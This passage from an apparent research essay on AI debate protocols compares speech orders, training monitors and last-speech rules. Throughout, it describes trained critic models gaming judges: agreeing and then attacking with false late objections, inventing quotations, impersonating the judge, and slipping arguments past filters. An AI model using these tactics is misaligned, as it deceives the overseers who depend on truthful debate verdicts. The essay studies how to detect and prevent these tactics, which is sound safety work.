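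These formulas assume that every extra turn is worth the same, but the agree-then-attack strategy gives reason to doubt this. Adding the order ABABA would test the assumption. If it holds, ABABA should end at 0.56 in the first example. A very different result would mean that the effect of an extra turn depends on who speaks last.

A more direct comparison breaks the alternation by using ABB, in which the critic speaks twice and the proposer never replies. ABA and ABB have the same number of turns, and can have the same number of words, but a different debater speaks last. Nobody would choose ABB as a practical format, but as a control it would show whether a third speech helps whoever gives it. If ABA improved on AB and ABB didn't, the benefit would have to come from the proposer's reply, not from length alone.

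Several other things would have to stay the same across formats:

- **Total words after the opening.** A 100-word limit per speech gives ABA twice as many words as AB. One set of runs should fix the total instead, for example at 300 words, split into one, two or three speeches.
- **Training on the opening.** If the trainer picks turns at random, the proposer's solution gets half the updates in AB but a quarter in ABAB. Each format should have the same number of updates to the solution.
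- **The judge.** Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit from ABA only with a weakened judge, so the experiment needs at least two strengths of judge.
- **Random seeds.** A single run per format can't separate an effect of turn order from luck.

The cost would be modest for small models. The MATH experimenters estimate about $250 for 100 training steps of ABAB. Five formats with two judges and three seeds would mean 30 runs, or roughly $7,500 at that price. The game tree is less suitable because it already takes about 52,500 debater calls, or $500, per question. Giving the critic 20 possible replies to each rebuttal would add a million calls and bring the cost to about $10,000 per question.

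### Warning signs during training

The proposer's accuracy is not enough to monitor, since it kept rising in the MATH experiment while the critic learned to mislead the judge. The overall share of correct verdicts can also hide a problem, because a judge that accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones may keep the same total. These three studies suggest tracking a wider set of measures:

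- **Rejected correct answers and accepted wrong answers, separately.** A rise in rejected correct answers suggests that the critic is exploiting the judge. A rise in accepted wrong answers points to the proposer.
- **Reward against accuracy.** If the proposer's reward rises while its accuracy on questions kept out of training stays flat or falls, it is learning to persuade.
- **How often the critic concedes.** A critic that stops conceding even when the answer is right has learned that honesty doesn't pay.
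- **Reversals between speeches.** In ABAB, the experimenter can count debates in which the critic first agrees and then attacks.
- **The effect of the last speech.** The experimenter can have the judge read finished debates again without the final speech. If the verdict depends more and more on that speech, and the changes aren't towards the truth, the last speaker is probably exploiting its position.
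- **Length and emphasis.** Word counts, bold type and capitals are easy to measure. Kenton and colleagues saw critiques grow longer when there was no word limit, and saw both debaters use bold type and capitals under the weakened judge.
- **Invented quotations and impersonation.** A program can check whether a quoted passage appears in the opponent's speech, and search for text that claims to speak for the judge.
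- **The judge's own reasoning.** Shorter evaluations that repeat one debater's points suggest that the judge has stopped checking for itself.

If both debaters improve at the same pace in self-play, their win rates stay level and they appear to have stopped improving. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested each proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and each critic against proposers chosen the same way. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. The researchers saw no sign of the two cycling through strategies that beat each other in turn.

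Several of these measures need questions with known answers, but the tasks where debate would be most useful don't have known answers. A developer could mix a small set of questions that do into training, as long as the set is large enough to detect changes that matter. With 200 correct answers at each check, a rise in the rejection rate from 20% to 30% would be distinguishable from chance, but a rise to 25% would not. A developer can count reversals, invented quotations and emphasis in every debate, because those counts don't require an answer key.

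## Rules for the last speech

In the ABAB training runs, the critic learned to agree at first and attack only when the proposer had no turns left. Researchers have proposed several rules that might stop this strategy from paying, and we can compare them by trying each one on the same late objection. Suppose the lease debate runs in the order ABAB:

1. Ana cites clause 14, which lets tenants leave after a year.
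2. Ben objects only that the tenant has to give written notice.
3. Ana replies that the tenant gave notice in January.
4. Ben quotes clause 31, which removes the right to leave from anyone who accepted a rent-free month.

Ben leaves out the amendment that deleted clause 31, so his objection is false, but Ana can no longer answer it. Suppose Ben wins 80% of such debates when his objection goes unanswered, and 10% when Ana can cite the amendment.

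### Simultaneous closings

If both debaters write their closings at the same time, Ben can't tailor his to Ana's, but he can still quote clause 31, and she still can't reply. She could mention the amendment as a precaution, but she would have to guess which of many possible objections he was saving.

The rule treats the two sides alike, because Ana can also save an argument for the end. In a comment under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky recommends simultaneous speeches as a partial remedy, since they remove one side's extra information. He warns that on their own they could encourage both debaters to hold arguments back. The judge would then have to choose between two closings that nobody had challenged.

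Barnes and colleagues had both debaters move at the same time, partly because they worried about first- and last-mover advantages. Their rules also let a debater answer an objection by conceding it, which makes it part of the debater's own argument, or by challenging it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. If Ben raises clause 31, Ana can challenge his objection and spend the next round on the amendment. An objection goes unanswered only in the last permitted round, when the dispute should be narrow enough for the judge to check.

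The drawback is that the whole debate then depends on one objection, because whoever wins the new round wins the debate. That suits a debater who is already losing. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. They also worried that a dishonest debater could delay the debate or create enough confusion to force a draw.

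### No new arguments in closings

For free-text debates, Elasky suggests that each side set out its full case at the start and afterwards raise an argument only in direct response to something new. Ana had already cited clause 14 before Ben's first speech, so he could have raised clause 31 then, and the judge should ignore it if he first raises it in his closing. If he raises it in his first speech, Ana can answer with the amendment.

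A rule against new arguments in the closing speech works only if the judge notices that an argument is new. The small Llama judge in the ABAB runs failed to notice when critics contradicted their own earlier speeches, so it might well miss a new argument too. A designer could have another model compare each closing with the earlier speeches and delete anything new before the judge reads it, but training would then reward closings that get past this filter. If the filter misses one disguised argument in ten, a critic that writes eight closings with one such argument in each has a 57% chance of getting at least one through.

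Ben could disguise his argument by presenting clause 31 as a response to Ana's point about notice, since notice matters only if the tenant has a right to leave. He could also list a dozen objections in his first speech, in a few words each, so that none is new when he develops it in his closing. Ana would have to answer all twelve without knowing which one he planned to use.

A strict ban on new arguments in the last speech also excludes true arguments that a debater finds late. In one of the programming debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the critic named an input that broke the program only in its final speech, and under a strict ban the judge would have had to ignore it. Arcadia Alignment found that critics without private reasoning often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Giving the critic time to reason privately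 before its first speech would make late discoveries less common.

A reader of the update by Barnes and Christiano proposed a version that would be easier to enforce. Both debaters first write a detailed case and read each other's. During the debate, they may quote short passages from either case. If Ana quotes a passage from Ben's case and calls it unsupported, Ben has to point to the sentences that support it. Like any rule that requires a full opening case, this only works when a debater can write out the whole argument.

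### The last word for the side with the burden of proof

A proposer makes a claim and a critic only has to cast doubt on it, so a designer might give the proposer the last word, as in ABA. Ben then has to raise clause 31 while Ana still has a turn, so she can answer by citing the amendment. But the proposer gets this advantage even when its answer is wrong. If Ana were wrong, Ben couldn't correct a misleading closing speech, and the judge might accept her answer.

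American policy debate combines this rule with a ban on new arguments. A two-person affirmative team argues for a proposal, and a two-person negative team argues against it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* presents the format as an existing solution to the last-mover problem.

| | Speech | Minutes, high school | Minutes, college | New arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 | Yes |
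| 2 | First negative constructive | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | Second negative constructive | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | First negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 | No |
| 6 | First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 | No |
| 7 | Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 6 | No |
| 8 | Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 6 | No |

A three-minute cross-examination follows each constructive speech. In the notation used for AI debates, the order of speeches is ABABBABA, where A is the affirmative and B is the negative. If the teams alternated throughout, the negative would speak last. The switch before the rebuttals gives the affirmative both the first speech and the last, but it also gives the negative two speeches in a row. This is unavoidable if the affirmative speaks first and last and both sides have the same number of speeches, because strict alternation would give the affirmative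 one more speech than the negative.

In high-school debate, the negative's two consecutive speeches total 13 minutes, and the affirmative has five minutes to answer them. Many competitors speak at about 300 words a minute, which works out to roughly 3,900 words against 1,500. The college times, 15 minutes and six, are about as lopsided.

If Ben's team raises clause 31 in speech 4, Ana's team can cite the amendment in speech 6, unless it is too busy with other objections. If Ben's team waits until speech 7, the judge should ignore the argument because it is new, and Ana's team can answer it in speech 8 anyway. Ana's team could still misdescribe the amendment in speech 8, because the ban on new arguments doesn't cover false statements about old ones.

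The shortest version for AI debaters would be ABBA. If nothing happens between the critic's two speeches, ABBA is the same as ABA with a longer critique. With a limit of 100 words per speech, the critic would have 200 words in a row, more than the longest limit Kenton and colleagues tested. ABA avoids this by giving the proposer one more speech than the critic.

Courts differ on which side speaks last. Under Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the prosecution argues first in American federal criminal trials, the defence replies and the prosecution rebuts. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so this order is ABA. In the Crown Court in England and Wales, the prosecution has the same burden, but the defence speaks last. The judge then sums up the case for the jury and can correct a misleading closing speech, which makes it safer to let either side speak last.

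Courts also limit late evidence. After the defence has presented its case, an American judge can let the prosecution call rebuttal witnesses to answer it, and can refuse evidence that belonged in the prosecution's main case. If the rebuttal raises something new, the judge can let the defence answer it. In closing speeches, lawyers must argue from evidence the court has already admitted, and an opponent can object immediately.

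These limits on evidence wouldn't by themselves stop Ben from mentioning clause 31 for the first time in his closing, because the whole lease would already be in evidence. The order of speeches would help Ana if she has the burden of proof and therefore closes last. The right to object could help AI debaters too. After the final speech, a designer could let Ana flag an argument as new in a few words, without giving her another turn, and have the judge rule only on whether it is new.

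### Paying for another turn

Barnes and Christiano proposed recursion payments to deal with a debater who keeps returning to the same question and so prevents the debate from reaching a claim the judge can settle. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses which part of the argument to examine next. If both would, a random draw selects one of them.

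Elasky suggests using the same payments against late objections. After Ben quotes clause 31, Ana can pay for another turn and cite the amendment. If a win is worth 1, the fee is 0.05, and her reply raises her chance of winning from 20% to 90%, she pays 0.05 for an expected gain of 0.7. Ben could pay to raise another false objection, but twenty payments would use up the full value of a win.

If Ana can predict how the judge will react, the fee limits how much she can lose to a late objection. She will pay it to answer any objection that lowers her chance of winning by more than five percentage points, as long as her reply would fully restore that chance. Ben can still benefit from smaller objections, because she won't pay to answer them. A lower fee would lead her to answer more of these, but it would also do less to deter stalling.

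The fee must be small if honest arguments need many rounds. Repeatedly halving a million-step computation until one step remains takes about twenty exchanges, so an honest debater who paid 0.05 for each would have no reward left. If Ben received Ana's payments, he could make false objections to collect them. If nobody received them, he could still lower her reward without losing any of his own. Refunding Ana when her reply changes the verdict would fix this, but the judge would have to decide both before and after the reply.

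Charging for replies also works only if debaters can detect when they are losing. A debater as overconfident as the models Prasad and Nguyen tested may not pay for a reply it badly needs.

### An unpredictable end

Another way to discourage Ben from waiting is to hide which speech will be the last. Suppose a random draw after every speech lets the debate continue with probability 0.8, for an average of five speeches. When Ben quotes clause 31, there is a 20% chance that the debate ends there and an 80% chance that Ana gets to reply. If the debate is effectively settled once she has cited the amendment, his overall chance of winning is

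$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24.$$

That is much lower than the 80% he gets when he is guaranteed the last word. Waiting is risky too, because he speaks again only if the debate continues through two more draws, which happens 64% of the time.

Ben can respond by putting a fresh false objection in every speech. If Ana opens and the debaters alternate, 44% of debates end just after one of his speeches, leaving the judge with an objection that Ana never answered. Honest debaters who need several turns to make their case are also at a disadvantage, because only 11% of debates would last another ten speeches. A designer can guarantee a minimum number of speeches before the first draw, but Ben could then safely withhold clause 31 until that minimum was nearly reached.

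Letting the judge choose when to stop avoids some of this bad luck. A judge surprised by clause 31 could ask Ana to respond, and her reply would show that the objection is false. But a judge who finds the clause decisive has no reason to ask, and would make the same mistake as a judge in the vacation example who stops at the passport objection. In training, debaters would probably learn to write speeches that sound conclusive, since these could persuade the judge to stop early. Requiring the judge to hear a reply to every new objection would prevent this, but the judge would have to recognise what was new, as under a ban on new arguments.

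### Penalties for false critiques

The experimenters who saw the agree-then-attack strategy suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Under this rule, Ana would cite the amendment, and Ben would receive the penalty as well as losing the debate. The judge or someone else has to decide whether the critique was spurious, because otherwise Ana could call every critique spurious.

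Suppose a critic gets 1 for a critique the judge accepts, loses $P$ for one the judge rejects as spurious, and gets 0 for conceding. If the judge accepts a particular false critique with probability $w$, making it is worth

$$w - (1-w)P,$$

which is negative only if $P$ is greater than $w/(1-w)$. When Ana can't reply, $w$ is 0.8, so the penalty has to be greater than 4. When she can, $w$ is 0.1 and any penalty above about 0.11 is enough.

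The same calculation applies to honest critics, because judges sometimes reject true critiques. If the judge accepts 70% of them, a penalty above 2.3 makes the expected payoff of a true critique negative. So if Ana can't reply, any penalty large enough to deter Ben would also silence honest critics, but if she can, a wide range of penalties would deter him without silencing them. The penalty therefore works best alongside another turn for the proposer and can't replace that turn.

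Critics could also avoid the penalty by being vague. Ana can disprove "Clause 31 removes her right to leave", but not "the argument for leaving looks incomplete". Kenton and colleagues encouraged something similar in the prompt for one version of their critic. If it found no error, it was to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed attention. Such a critique can be useful, but it would be hard to prove spurious.

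For invented quotations, a program could apply the penalty without asking the judge. Ben quotes clause 31 accurately, however, so he would escape it.

A designer could instead reward critics for conceding when the answer is right. Elasky thinks concessions make little sense in a proposer-critic debate without such a reward. But if the reward is too large, the critic may stop looking for errors. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did about as well as, or worse than, training against the judge alone.

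### Whether human formats transfer

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* argues for borrowing rules from human debate because people have already spent decades finding and closing loopholes in them. The argument draws on three years of competitive debating in high school. The paper acknowledges that the positions people defend in policy debate are often ridiculous, and that an AI version might be cumbersome and expensive. But it argues that when competitors exploit a rule, designers should refine it instead of returning to a simpler format, and it proposes testing policy-debate rules against a plainer protocol.

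Two former debaters who have since worked on AI debate disagree. David Africa, who won a major international tournament in a parliamentary format, thinks human debate teaches more about how AI debate could fail than about how to make it work. He recalls debaters misusing phrases such as "structural reasons" and speaking very fast because judges rewarded it. Elasky, once highly ranked in the one-on-one Lincoln-Douglas format, says that competition has removed most of the rules in the formats under the most pressure, leaving only the two sides, the speech times and an announced topic that the debaters often don't discuss.

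Africa also objects that additional roles and rules make debate harder to analyse and could weaken the benefit of self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. This is a stronger objection to copying all eight speeches of policy debate than to borrowing one rule from it. Proposers and critics already have different roles, and ABA gives the proposer the last word without adding a new role. A ban on new arguments doesn't need new roles either, but it needs a judge who can apply it.

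Both sides in this dispute rely mainly on personal experience. The sceptics' examples show that long use doesn't make a format resistant to gaming, and AI debaters in training would probably find loopholes faster than students do. A format can also serve its original purpose and still be unsuitable for oversight. Tournament organisers need a fair contest, in which equally skilled teams win about half their debates on either side, whereas a developer using debate for oversight needs the correct side to win nearly every time. Win rates by side or speaking position could therefore show that a tournament format is balanced, but not that its judges find the truth.

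### What researchers have tested on trained models

The three training-related studies from 2026 directly compared only one of these rules, giving the proposer the last word. With Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, ABA did better than AB. The judge's reliability still declined during training, at about the same rate as under AB with the standard judge, but from a lower starting point. The rebuttal prompt required the proposer to argue against the critique and not recommend a winner, but it didn't forbid new arguments. The result therefore applies only to having the last word, not to policy debate's combination of the last word with a ban on new arguments.

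Arcadia Alignment tested the same order using best-of-n and got mixed results. Rebuttals made results worse on the Lean proofs. The group repeated the analysis on 30 randomly chosen questions that its debater sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The pattern was similar, but the gain from rebuttals on the grid puzzles was larger.

The evidence on simultaneous closings is less direct. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters for multi-turn debates, but it examined how judges' accuracy changed as the debaters became more skilled, not the effect of simultaneous closings. Khan and colleagues used three simultaneous rounds, but they selected the most persuasive drafts instead of training the debaters against the judge.

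None of the three 2026 studies tested a ban on new arguments, recursion payments, an unpredictable end or a penalty for spurious critiques. The experimenters behind the ABAB runs proposed the penalty and simultaneous final statements, but were unsure whether such fixes would make the protocol robust or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

Their set-up would be a good place to test these rules, because the critic is already known to learn the agree-then-attack strategy there. An experimenter could train critics on the original ABAB format and on six variants, one per rule, using three random seeds for each. The 21 runs would cost about $5,250 at their estimate of $250 each, plus the cost of any extra turns. The share of debates in which the critic reverses its position would show whether a rule had stopped the strategy. The experimenter should also track how often the judge rejects correct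 answers, since a critic that can no longer save its false objection for the end might make it earlier.
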